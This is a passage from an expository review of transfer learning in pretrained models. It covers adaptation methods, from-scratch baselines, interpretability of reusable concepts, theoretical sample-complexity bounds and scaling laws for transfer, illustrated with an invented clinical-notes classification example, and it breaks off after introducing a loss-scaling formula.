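# Transfer learning and reusable concepts in larger pretrained models: the evidence on downstream generalisation

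## What transfer and reusable concepts mean, and what has to be shown

Transfer learning means training a model on one large body of data and then using it for a different task. Pretraining is the first, long training run on broad data, such as web text, before anyone has chosen a specific task. A downstream task is one that people later use the pretrained model for. Larger pretrained models often do better on downstream tasks, and a common explanation is that they have learned concepts they can reuse. For example, a model that has learned from ordinary prose how people deny things doesn't have to learn this again from hospital records. This explanation combines a claim about size with a claim about mechanism, and either could be true without the other.

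Suppose a hospital wants to find every patient who arrived with chest pain, which is recorded only in doctors' free-text notes. Clinicians have read 200 notes and marked each one yes or no. Small labelled sets like this are common in medicine because labelling takes expert knowledge, which is expensive. *Keyword-optimized template insertion for clinical note classification via prompt-based learning* responds to this limitation by studying how to prompt models with few examples. The hospital starts with a model that was pretrained on a large amount of text but not trained to classify notes. When the model processes a note, each layer turns the words into a long list of numbers, called activations. The pattern of activations for a given input is its representation. Transfer can help if the pretrained model's representations already separate notes by features that matter for the new task.

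*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* tracked two clinical language models, with one and seven billion parameters (adjustable weights), throughout pretraining. Reading comprehension improved as the models saw more text, but their ability to predict outcomes from clinical notes without labelled examples stayed near or below chance. The paper concludes that this predictive ability has to come from fine-tuning, meaning further training on data from the downstream task.

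The idea of reuse is older than language models. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments that copied layers from one image network into another. The first layers, which detect edges and blobs of colour, were useful for almost any image task, while later layers were more specific to the original one. Copied layers helped less as the two tasks grew further apart, though even layers from a distant task could work better than random ones. Language models followed within a few years. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) traces their development from early gains with pretrained text models in 2015 to OpenAI's first GPT in 2018 and the much larger GPT-3 in 2020, which could pick up tasks from a few examples in its prompt. There were also early doubts about scale. *Exploring the Limits of Large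 Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) examined more than 4,800 experiments with image models and found that as accuracy on the pretraining task rose, accuracy on most downstream tasks levelled off well short of 100%.

### Four ways of applying a model

The hospital can use its 200 notes in four ways. With a linear probe, it freezes the model, records the activations for each note and trains a linear classifier on them, which means finding one weighted sum of the activations that separates yes from no. With an adapter, it freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of added ones. The usual kind, LoRA, adds to each large weight matrix *W* the product of two thin matrices, *BA*. Their shared inner dimension is the adapter's rank, which sets its capacity. With full fine-tuning, the hospital trains every weight in the model. With in-context learning, it changes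 no weights and instead gives the model a prompt containing some labelled notes and a new note to label.

These methods can rank the same models differently because they reward different things. A probe favours a model that already represents the answer linearly, full fine-tuning favours one that further training can easily change, and in-context learning favours one that can work out a task from its prompt. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) compared 26 pretrained models of EEG, the electrical activity of the brain, on 23 tasks. Of the 325 possible pairs of models, 80 changed order between the linear probe and full fine-tuning. Larger models in the paper's own series also gained more consistently from fine-tuning than from probing. The paper's hypothesis is that larger models learn more general representations, which need more adjustment to suit any one task. Part of the disagreement may also come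 from the probe's design. When the classifier received the whole ordered set of activations instead of their average, mean accuracy rose from 44.74% to 49.61% with the same frozen models.

In *EMG-FM-Bench*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the same comparison on electrical signals from muscles, with nine pretrained models and 19 classification datasets. Overall rankings under the two methods agreed well (a rank correlation of 0.88), but the best model under the probe was also the best after full fine-tuning on only one of the 19 datasets. In the MOMENT family, the 125-million-parameter version beat the 40-million one by 52.2% to 41.9% under the probe but lost to it by 46.8% to 60.1% after full fine-tuning. In vision research, *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) had already described accuracy under the two methods as "largely uncorrelated".

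In-context learning also gives different results from fine-tuning. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 language models, of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, invented languages made of symbol strings that follow a grammar. They then checked whether each model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Larger models were better at in-context learning, but size made no difference to fine-tuning, where all the models ended up near the same optimum. More pretraining can even make a model better before fine-tuning but worse afterwards. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (word pieces) beat the one pretrained on 2.3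 trillion before fine-tuning, but did worse on several benchmarks afterwards. They did not see this in a 7-billion-parameter model over the same range.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, subtracted a model's activations before adaptation from its activations afterwards, and split the change into a part common to all inputs and a part that varies with the input. For LoRA, across 18 language models and 17 tasks, the change pointed in nearly the same direction for every input (an average cosine of 0.91, where 1 means identical directions), and the common part alone kept 85% of the gain from adaptation. Full fine-tuning was similar, with an average cosine of 0.90, while in-context learning relied more on changes that vary with the input. The effects of the two parts are not cleanly separable, because LoRA without the common part still kept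 61% of its gain. Even so, LoRA and full fine-tuning seem to change models in similar ways, and a result from either may not carry over to prompting.

### Transfer as a difference

A downstream score by itself does not measure transfer. Some of the hospital's accuracy would have come from the 200 notes and the design of the network even if nobody had pretrained it. To find out how much, the hospital needs a from-scratch baseline: a model of the same size and design that starts from random weights and trains only on the downstream data. Transfer is then

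*T*(*N*, *D*) = *P*(*N*, *D*) − *S*(*N*, *D*),

where *N* is the size of the model, *D* the number of labelled examples, *P* the score of the pretrained model after adaptation and *S* the score of its from-scratch twin. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, use this definition, averaged over tasks, with full fine-tuning as the method of adaptation.

Pretraining can improve results greatly, but it can also make them worse. In *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026), speech recognisers trained from random weights on 82 hours of recordings did 60 to 77 points worse than their pretrained counterparts. The researchers had not tuned the random-weight runs. Tuning would close some of the gap, but they doubt it would close much, since 82 hours is far too little to learn speech from scratch. In the muscle-signal study, the larger version of MOMENT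 did 10.5 points worse with pretraining than without it.

The baseline matters most for claims about size. Here are some invented results for the hospital, as accuracy on notes that no model saw in training:

| Model | Pretrained, then fine-tuned | Same model from scratch | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 78% | 66% | 12 points |
| Large | 83% | 71% | 12 points |

The large model is also five points better without pretraining, so its advantage comes from being a stronger learner on this task, not from better transfer. Comparing only the pretrained scores would hide this. Wu and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in Chronos-2, a family of forecasting models. After fine-tuning on muscle signals, the larger pretrained model scored 56.5% and the smaller 54.3%; trained from scratch, they scored 40.4% and 38.2%. Pretraining raised the larger model's score by 16.0 points and the smaller's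 by 16.1.

The error can also go in the opposite direction. A large network trained from scratch on only 200 notes may memorise them. If its score fell to 61%, transfer would rise to 22 points even though the pretrained model had not improved. A study therefore has to report both scores, not just the gap.

Studies that use other baselines measure different things. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026), in *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, compared frozen pretrained models with frozen random ones, training only the classifier on top. Pretraining added 2.29, 1.43 and 1.76 points for the small, base and large versions of MOMENT, so the gain showed no upward trend with size. This comparison measures what pretrained weights add when the network is frozen, and a random network trained on the task might well have done better. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized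 Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, found that simple models tuned on the target task alone matched or beat the pretrained models of the day in genomics, satellite imaging and time series. That comparison is relevant to a hospital deciding what to buy, but it doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of model design.

Comparing a pretrained model of one size with an unpretrained model of another mixes the effect of pretraining with the effect of size. In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026), a compact pretrained network classified cell images with 90.00% accuracy, while a much larger network from the same family reached 87.99% when trained from scratch and 91.35% when pretrained. Pretraining therefore added 3.36 percentage points for the larger network, and the larger size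 added 1.35 points when both networks were pretrained.

### What counts as a reusable concept

Researchers who look inside models usually talk about features, but the word has no settled meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several uses, including a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations and a component of a circuit (the set of model parts that together produce a behaviour). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) also distinguishes the vehicle, the thing inside the network, from the content, the property it represents. Single neurons make poor vehicles because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The most useful sense for questions of transfer is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent a property, though they have to show that it does.

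A reusable concept is an internal representation of one property that works the same way across different contexts or tasks. Suppose a model's pretraining text contained few clinical notes with phrases like "patient denies chest pain", but many descriptions of recipes without dairy and films without a plot. If the model represents absence the same way throughout, training on 200 notes could be enough to connect that representation to chest pain. If it represents absence differently in each kind of text, it would have to learn denial from scratch. To prove that the concept explains the transfer, researchers must show that the representation exists, that it is the same across tasks, and that transfer fails without it.

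Existence is the easiest to test. Researchers freeze the model and train a probe to tell denied symptoms from reported ones, then compare its score with a null baseline, the score the same probe gets when there is nothing to find. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) turns this into a ratio for semantic roles, that is, who did what to whom in a sentence:

(frozen − random) / (full − random),

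where the terms are the scores of the frozen model, a random baseline and full fine-tuning. If those were 60, 40 and 80, the ratio would be 0.5, and half of what fine-tuning can reach above the baseline would already be available beforehand. Even this is a slightly generous measure of what pretraining left behind, because the "frozen" model in that study still trains its token embeddings, the vectors through which words enter the network. A successful probe also leaves open whether the model uses what the probe found. The hospital's model might carry a perfectly good representation of denial and sort the notes by length.

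*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) gives a precise measure of sameness, called the abstraction score. Suppose a network sees squares and circles in red and in blue. Subtracting the average representation of a red circle from that of a red square gives a direction for shape, and the blue shapes give a second direction in the same way. The abstraction score is the cosine between the two directions. At 1, the network represents shape identically in both colours, and a probe trained on red shapes works on blue ones. At 0, the red probe is useless on blue shapes, and below 0 it points the wrong way. The hospital could apply the same calculation to denied and reported symptoms in its notes and to absent and present things in film reviews.

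To show that the denial direction is necessary for transfer, researchers would have to remove it from the pretrained model, adapt the damaged model to the 200 notes and see whether its score drops towards the from-scratch baseline. They would also have to remove an unrelated direction of similar strength for comparison, since any damage might lower the score. The result is harder to interpret under full fine-tuning, because training may rebuild what the researchers removed. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls something a feature only if strengthening or suppressing it changes the behaviour associated with the concept. That condition concerns behaviour in general, though, and a direction can influence what a model writes without being the reason the model transfers.

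*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) measured how linearly ten language models represented 17 kinds of relation before fine-tuning, and how well each relation generalised afterwards. The two correlated very strongly, at about 0.87 on average. This is consistent with linear concepts causing the generalisation, but the same correlation could arise if relations that appear often in the pretraining text became both more linear and easier to extend. Pretraining can also help for reasons that have little to do with concepts, and may simply give training a better starting point. *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2019) attributes much of the improvement in its networks to steadier gradients, the signals used to adjust each weight during training.

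### Three questions and the studies that can answer them

The evidence has to show whether increasing a model's size improves transfer, whether reusable concepts cause the improvement, and what happens to it when there is little data for fine-tuning. Most studies can help answer only one of these questions.

Isolating the effect of size requires models that differ only in size, each with its own from-scratch baseline. Surveys of published models cover far more tasks but cannot isolate size. Chen and colleagues compared 30 EEG models and found no consistent relation between parameter count and downstream score, but they note that the models also differ in design, pretraining data and training method. Such a survey is good evidence on whether choosing a larger model usually improves results, but weaker evidence on the effect of size itself.

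Probes and similarity scores can show that a model represents a concept and that tasks share that representation. Showing that transfer depends on the representation requires an intervention, either removing it or altering the pretraining data that produced it. Experiments with invented concepts help because the experimenter knows what the model could have encountered before. Ghosh and colleagues chose artificial languages partly because they rule out contamination, which is the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data. Theoretical work identifies the assumptions under which a shared representation would reduce the data a new task needs.

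Finding out whether pretraining helps when labelled data is scarce requires comparing the pretrained model with its twin at several sizes of labelled set. Two studies that did this seem to disagree. Hernandez and colleagues moved language models from English text to Python code and found that pretraining helped more when there was less code for fine-tuning. With plenty of code, their smallest models did better when trained from scratch. Chen and colleagues found the reverse in EEG, where the average gain grew from 0.4% to 8.2% as the labelled data rose from 2% of the training set to all of it. They think a pretrained model needs a fair number of labels before it can align its general representations with a specific task. The studies may disagree partly because they measure the gain differently. Hernandez and colleagues measure effective data transferred, which is the extra data a from-scratch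 model would need to catch up, while Chen and colleagues measure the difference in classification score. With very few labels, the pretrained model and its twin may both score close to chance, so the difference in score would be small even if pretraining replaced a lot of data. The hospital cannot tell in advance which pattern its 200 notes will follow, and would have to train both models on 50, 100 and 200 of them to find out.

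## Theory: when shared features reduce the data a new task needs

Whether 200 labelled notes are enough depends on how much the model still has to learn from them. For very simple models, theorists can calculate this in advance if they assume that the old and new tasks have something in common. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) did this for the case where every task is a linear regression, in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*.

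Each example consists of *d* input numbers. Every task depends on them only through the same *k* weighted sums, with *k* much smaller than *d*. These sums are the shared features, and each task combines them using *k* weights of its own. There are *T* source tasks with *n* examples each, which stand in for pretraining, and a new task with *m* examples. The learner first fits the shared features and the source tasks' weights together, using all *nT* source examples. It then freezes the features and fits only *k* weights to the new task, as a linear probe does. In units of the noise variance, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected error beyond that of the best possible predictor is at most about

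*dk*/(*nT*) + *k*/*m*.

Regression on the new task alone gives *d*/*m*. Each term is roughly the number of unknowns divided by the number of examples available to estimate them. The shared features involve *dk* unknowns, but data from every source task helps to estimate these, so only *k* unknowns are left for the new task.

With *d* = 1000, *k* = 10, *n* = 1000, *T* = 100 and *m* = 100, the first term is 10,000/100,000 = 0.1 and the second is 10/100 = 0.1, totalling 0.2. Learning from scratch gives 1000/100 = 10, and the new task would need 5,000 examples instead of 100 to bring that down to 0.2. These figures illustrate the scaling but aren't guaranteed, because the theorem requires *n* to be well above *d* and here they are equal. The bound also averages over new tasks that favour no particular feature. For one fixed new task, Du and colleagues' version comes to about 1.2, still far below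 10.

Earlier theory struggled to explain why pretraining on a few tasks with a lot of data helps. According to Du and colleagues, in 2016 Maurer and colleagues treated tasks as random draws and obtained an error of 1/√*T* + 1/√*m*, which doesn't improve with more examples per source task. Du and colleagues avoid this by requiring the source tasks to cover what the new task needs. They add that one source task with many classes can replace many separate tasks if the classes are varied enough. This makes the result more relevant to language models, whose single pretraining task is to predict the next token from a large vocabulary. However, the proof uses squared error and linear features.

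The size of the model doesn't appear in the bound. In the version for nonlinear networks, *dk* is replaced by a measure of how many different representations the network could learn, which tends to grow with the network. With the same source data, a larger network would then get a weaker guarantee, unless the smaller one can't express the shared features at all. Du and colleagues also prove that limiting the size of the weights can replace limiting the number of features, so making a network wider need not weaken the guarantee. But in every version they assume that the source and target tasks have a common structure. The theorem shows how many examples shared features save, but it isn't evidence that a real language model has them.

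### Why the source tasks have to differ

A learner can fail to learn a feature that the new task needs, even when the source tasks and the new task draw on the same set of features. It sees only the answers to the source tasks, not the features themselves. Suppose that one of the ten features marks whether a statement is a denial, and that none of the 100 source tasks depends on it. A representation that includes this feature will then predict the source answers no better than one with a useless feature in its place. However much source data it has, the learner cannot tell which representation is better, and the hospital discovers the gap only when it tries to classify "patient denies chest pain".

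Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, turned this into a general definition of task diversity. Take any candidate representation and compare it with the true one, refitting the task-specific part each time. The candidate has some average extra loss on the source tasks, and some extra loss on the worst new task of interest. The source tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every candidate,

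worst extra loss on a new task ≤ (average extra loss on source tasks)/ν + ε.

If ν is close to zero, a representation can look almost perfect during pretraining and still fail on the new task. Their error bound, again without constants and logarithms, is

(1/ν) × √[(*C*(*H*) + *T* × *C*(*F*))/(*nT*)] + √[*C*(*F*)/*m*],

where *C*(*H*) is the complexity of the shared representation and *C*(*F*) that of the part specific to each task. Halving ν doubles the first term, and it takes four times as many examples per source task to undo the damage. When the task-specific parts are linear, diversity requires the tasks' weight vectors to point in every direction of the feature space, so there have to be at least as many source tasks as features. *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions* (2021) notes that this count was known only for linear predictors, and asks how many tasks nonlinear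 ones would need.

The new task's inputs must also overlap with those used in pretraining. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026) proves a similar transfer result and notes that training does not constrain the learned features where there are no training inputs. A common way to avoid this problem is to assume that any input the new task can produce could also have appeared in pretraining. *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data* (2026) calls this a strong assumption for unstructured data. For example, hospital notes full of local abbreviations may fall outside what pretraining could have included.

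Even a strong relationship between tasks may not be enough if the learner doesn't know which source tasks are useful. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) proves that adapting without that knowledge can be impossible even when all the tasks share the same best classifier. The result doesn't assume a low-dimensional shared representation, so it doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, but it does show how much their result depends on that assumption. When the assumption holds, computation is less of an obstacle. *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026) gives a gradient-based method for the linear case that matches the best known rate for such methods, *dk*²/(*nT*) + *k*/*m*, up to logarithmic factors.

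Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume a shared representation, and they assume that the network can express it exactly. They add a reason why broad pretraining data might matter more than a large quantity of narrow data.

### Better pretrained models and simpler adapters

In bounds like these, the error has the form *M*⁻ᵃ + *m*⁻ᵇ, where *M* is the total number of pretraining examples and *m* is the number of labelled examples for the new task. More pretraining shrinks the first term but leaves *b* unchanged, so each additional labelled example reduces the error by the same amount as before. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, argue that such bounds can't explain measured power laws, in which larger pretrained models need fewer examples for fine-tuning.

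Their alternative is a property they call caulkability, after the filling of gaps. They split a pretrained model into a feature extractor, which processes the input, and a head, which produces the answer. The target function is caulkable if the model can reproduce it to within a chosen error with a small adapter between the two parts. Their example is a model that has learned to recognise beds in photographs and now has to recognise them in clip art. If the clip-art features are a rotated and shifted copy of the photograph features, the adapter only has to learn the rotation and shift, which takes much less data than learning what a bed looks like.

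How much data the adapter needs depends on β, which is larger for simpler families of adapters. With about *J* adjustable parameters, an adapter can get within roughly *J*⁻ᵝ of any member of the family. The error then falls as *m*⁻ʳ, up to logarithms, where

*r* = 2αβ/(2αβ + 1)

and α, between 0 and 1, measures the smoothness of the head. With α = 1, raising β from 1 to 2 raises *r* from 2/3 to 4/5. Ignoring constants, the harder adapter would need about 580 labelled notes to match what the simpler one achieves with 200. If more pretraining makes the necessary adapter simpler, each labelled example becomes more valuable.

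Fukuchi and colleagues assume that the adapter shrinks. They prove that a shrinking adapter is sufficient for this kind of scaling, but leave open how to train a model that has one. "Scale" in the theorem means the amount of pretraining data, not the number of parameters. The error rate may not improve if pretraining has learned only the easy parts. In their example, the target function is a sequence of stages, and the hardest stage sets the error rate. The pretrained model handles the first and last stages, so the rate does not improve if the hardest stage is one of those left to the adapter.

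Two small experiments vary parameter count. On clip art, an image network with 68 million parameters did best with a single-layer adapter, while one with 26 million needed a deeper one. The pattern was similar for image encoders of 86 and 303 million parameters connected to a small language model. Each experiment compares only two sizes, so the evidence is only suggestive, and adapter depth is an indirect measure of how many examples a model needs. Caulkability assumes less than the account of reusable concepts, because it doesn't require any particular concept to have its own direction in activation space, but it still assumes that most of the solution is already in the pretrained model.

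### Reusing old features and learning new ones

A pretrained model may contain the right features but fail to use them. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies this in diagonal linear networks, which are about the simplest networks that learn features. Each input coordinate has its own path through the network, and its effect on the output depends on the product of a first-layer and a second-layer weight. Pretraining leaves larger first-layer weights on the coordinates it used. When there is little fine-tuning data, many solutions fit it perfectly, and the pretrained weights influence which one fine-tuning finds.

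Anguita and colleagues show that training finds the solution that minimises a penalty, which they describe with two numbers. The first, the ℓ-order, runs from 1, where training favours solutions that use few coordinates, to 2, where it favours solutions spread over many. The second, pretraining dependence, runs from 0, where the old task has no influence, to −1, where a coordinate that pretraining used twice as strongly is penalised half as much. The sum of the two can never be less than 1. Training therefore cannot combine the fullest reuse of old features with any preference for sparse solutions, or the strongest preference for sparse solutions with any influence from pretraining.

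The best balance between reusing pretrained features and favouring sparse solutions depends on how the tasks overlap, which the researchers controlled. Full reuse did best when the new task used the same coordinates as the old one. When the tasks shared no coordinates, favouring sparse solutions and mostly ignoring pretraining worked better, and when the new task used only a few of the old coordinates, a mixture of the two did best. The scale of the initial weights determined which balance a network used. At some scales the network ignored pretraining even when the overlap was complete, so a failure to transfer doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant features.

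The theory treats the overlap between tasks' features as a parameter that can be zero, but it assumes that the features are separate input coordinates. Its error formulas rest on the replica method, a technique from physics that isn't fully rigorous, though simulations agreed with them. Anguita and colleagues also pretrained an image network on 98 classes and fine-tuned it on two others. Starting with smaller weights in the early layers improved the results, as the theory predicts, but they couldn't control how many features the classes shared. Declèves and Boursier (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, analyse the favourable case where the pretrained weights mark the relevant coordinates cleanly and with the right signs. Fine-tuning then needs about as many examples as a standard sparse regression method that explicitly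 uses the coordinates pretraining marked.

Pretraining can also help a model learn a feature it doesn't already have. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) consider a target made up of the sum of *p* + 1 features, each responding to one direction in the input. The pretrained network already represents *p* of them exactly and has one spare neuron, with tiny input weights pointing in a random direction. During fine-tuning, the output weights adjust much faster than the neurons. Because the spare neuron's input weights are tiny, it needs a large output weight to have any effect. That large output weight amplifies the neuron's gradient, so it turns quickly towards the missing feature while the other neurons hardly move.

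Boursier and Flammarion prove that a number of examples proportional to *d* is enough to find the missing feature, however many features the network already has. Learning everything from scratch would take at least on the order of *pd* examples. In their experiment, *p* was 20, *d* was 500 and there were 4,000 examples, far fewer than the roughly 10,000 unknowns in the full problem. Fine-tuning at two speeds came close to the solution. A linear probe couldn't, because it can only recombine features the network already has. Ordinary full fine-tuning did worse because it damaged the old features.

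The proof requires the features to be at right angles to each other and *d* to be at least of order *p*², though the experiment relaxed the first condition. It also assumes that the new task uses all *p* of the old features and that pretraining has learned them perfectly. The new task needs less data because only the missing feature has to be learned. So if the hospital's model picks up an unfamiliar abbreviation from a few notes, it need not have represented that abbreviation beforehand.

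### Why larger models keep rare features

None of these theorems explains why a model with more parameters should have more useful features. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer an explanation based on features competing for limited capacity. They train a network that can hold only *N* features on a mixture of regression tasks, each with its own features. They prove that the best network keeps the *N* features with the highest utility, where a feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's strength.

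In an invented example, a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare task 5%, and each task's features have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. Multiplying strength by frequency gives the common task's features utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore uses them all for the common task, and it would need room for a fifth to learn anything about the rare one. More data wouldn't help the four-feature network learn the rare task, because the ranking of utilities would stay the same.

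Training makes the competition between common and rare tasks worse. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task's examples for a while and then supplied them in a burst, keeping the task's overall frequency constant. Small networks learned a little from each burst, but updates from the common tasks erased it before the next one. Larger networks already fit the common tasks well, so those tasks produced only weak updates, and learning on the rare task could accumulate.

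Huang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in language models. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, and inserted examples of two artificial tasks, comparing tokens according to a hidden order and modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). The examples appeared at rates from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rarer, and they also gave correct answers for pairs they hadn't seen in training. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text overlapped with the direction for learning the comparison task, with an average cosine of 0.10 and a lot of variation. In the billion-parameter model, the average was almost exactly zero. Huang and colleagues regard this as one of several reasons that scale helps. They didn't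 test the largest models or models trained for unusually long.

A larger model might therefore have kept a feature for denial that a smaller one had no room for, and the hospital would then need fewer notes. This explanation would connect size to transfer, but it combines two theories with incompatible assumptions. Du and colleagues assume that tasks share features, while Huang and colleagues assume in their mathematical model that they don't. In that model, a larger network does better on more tasks because it has room to learn each one separately, without reusing features. A large language model could do well on clinical notes for the same reason, if its pretraining text contained enough of them.

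## Scaling experiments: how much data a larger model saves

Researchers can measure directly whether larger pretrained models need less data for a new task by training models of the same design at many sizes, fine-tuning each on different amounts of data and fitting a formula to the results. Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Hernandez and colleagues, who took language models pretrained on English text and fine-tuned them on Python code.

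### Transfer measured as data saved

Hernandez and colleagues trained transformers, the standard design for language models, in three ways. Before training on Python, some models pretrained on English text, some pretrained on an equal mix of English text and code in other programming languages, and the rest had no pretraining. Model sizes and Python datasets each covered about four orders of magnitude. The researchers measured each model's loss on unseen Python, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A lower loss means better prediction, and the unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

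When trained on a small, fixed amount of Python, from-scratch models soon stopped improving with size because they had too little data, while pretrained models kept improving as they grew. Each pretrained model was matched with a from-scratch model of the same size, so this is direct evidence that size improves transfer, at least from English to Python.

Hernandez and colleagues expressed the benefit as effective data transferred, *D_T*, the extra Python a from-scratch twin would need to catch up. They found that

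*D_T* = *k* × *D_F*ᵅ × *N*ᵝ,

where *D_F* is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and *N* is the number of parameters, leaving out the embeddings. The formula holds when data is scarce, meaning at most 10% of what a model of that size would need to come within 1% of its loss with unlimited Python. The fitted values were:

| Pretraining data | *k* | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 1.9 × 10⁴ | 0.18 | 0.38 |
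| Half text, half code other than Python | 2.1 × 10⁵ | 0.096 | 0.38 |

Suppose a model with 40 million parameters is fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, which is as much text as 200 hospital notes of 1,500 characters each. For pretraining on text, 300,000 to the power 0.18 is about 9.7, and 40 million to the power 0.38 is about 774. Multiplying these together and then by 19,000 gives a saving of 1.4 × 10⁸ characters, about 475 times the Python used for fine-tuning. Hernandez and colleagues estimate a saving of about 1,000 times for the same case from a plot of their measurements. The formula summarises many models and datasets on logarithmic scales, so it can easily be wrong by a factor of two for any one of them. If the pretraining data also includes other programming languages, the formula gives about 5.5 × 10⁸ characters, or 1,800 times.

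A tenfold increase in model size raises *D_T* about as much as a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data. Ten times as many parameters multiply *D_T* by 10 to the power 0.38, or about 2.4, and a hundred times as much Python multiplies it by 100 to the power 0.18, or about 2.3. Data has the smaller effect partly because extra Python adds little when nearly all the effective data comes from pretraining. The saving shrinks relative to the fine-tuning dataset as that dataset grows. With 3 million characters instead of 300,000, the same model would save about 72 times its fine-tuning data.

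Like a difference in scores, *D_T* can rise just because larger from-scratch models get worse on small datasets. In this experiment, the from-scratch losses levelled off while the pretrained losses kept falling, so the increase came from improvement in the pretrained models.

The English text may have contained some Python, in which case part of the apparent transfer would be contamination. Hernandez and colleagues didn't measure how much Python it contained, but they tested its effect. Without any fine-tuning, their larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. The researchers then added that much Python to the pretraining data. If stray Python had explained the original result, this equivalent amount should have doubled, but it rose by a factor of 4.5. They concluded that most of the benefit came from the English text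 itself.

They also extended the formula to a model the size of GPT-3 fine-tuned on almost no Python. Pretraining on text would then be worth about 3.7 × 10⁸ characters of Python, and 300 characters of examples would multiply that by 2.8. They suggest this as one reason large models can learn from a few examples in a prompt, but call the estimate speculative. It assumes a model about 100 times larger than their largest and a dataset about 100,000 times smaller than their smallest. It also treats examples in a prompt as equivalent to fine-tuning data, although Ghosh and colleagues later found that model size affects prompt-based learning and fine-tuning differently.

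### Where the saving shrinks or reverses

The smallest models, with a million parameters, did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Even with 10 or 100 times the data that a from-scratch model needs to get close to its best loss, small pretrained models hadn't caught up. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because pretraining seems to leave the weights in a state that is hard for later training to change. They didn't check whether better training settings would fix the problem, and they say large models might behave differently with that much data.

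The training settings are a weakness of the whole experiment. Hernandez and colleagues took them from earlier work on training language models from scratch, and tried other learning rates in only a few cases. On the smallest datasets, training ended before the learning rate had finished its planned initial rise. They tested only transformers trained on next-token prediction, with Python as the only target, so they couldn't say whether the formula would hold for labelled tasks like the hospital's.

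The effect of model size was reversed for electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) pretrained more than 120 models, with 20,000 to 200 million parameters, on 2.3 million recordings. They then fitted the formula for *D_T* to six medical tasks, using transformers pretrained on labelled diagnoses. Pretraining saved data on every task, but the exponent for model size was always negative, so smaller models saved relatively more.

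The exponent for fine-tuning data also differed from the one for Python, lying between 1.78 and 2.59 on three tasks close to the pretraining diagnoses. When this exponent is above 1, the amount of data saved grows faster than the labelled dataset, so pretraining multiplies the effective size of a large dataset by more than that of a small one. Chen and colleagues' EEG result was similar, but they measured a difference in score. Li and colleagues measured data saved, as Hernandez and colleagues did, so the choice of measure is unlikely to be the only reason the EEG and Python results disagreed.

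Still, the heart result is weaker evidence against size than it looks. The pretraining labels covered only six diagnoses, which may have taught the models a narrow set of features. In a separate comparison, models pretrained without labels were up to 7.6 times more efficient at turning progress on the pretraining data into progress on unseen clinical tasks, but Li and colleagues didn't report the *D_T* fit for those models. They also estimated the exponents from points picked at random on smoothed curves, so the values are rough. *D_T* can also fall with size even when larger pretrained models are better, if the from-scratch models improve faster.

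In particle physics, *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) compares models trained from scratch with models pretrained on four data mixtures, at twelve sizes and with five runs of each combination. Pretraining that included hypothetical particles lowered the loss at every size, and lowered it most for the larger models. This doesn't directly contradict the heart result, because it is a difference in loss rather than in data saved. A larger model can gain more in loss from pretraining and still save less data relative to a model of the same size trained from scratch.

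### Laws that predict the loss itself

Hernandez and colleagues couldn't find a good formula for their from-scratch results, so their law predicts how much data pretraining saves but not the final loss. Later researchers fitted the loss directly. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took a formula from earlier work on images:

*L* = (*A* × *p*⁻ᵅ + *G*) × *f*⁻ᵝ + *E*.

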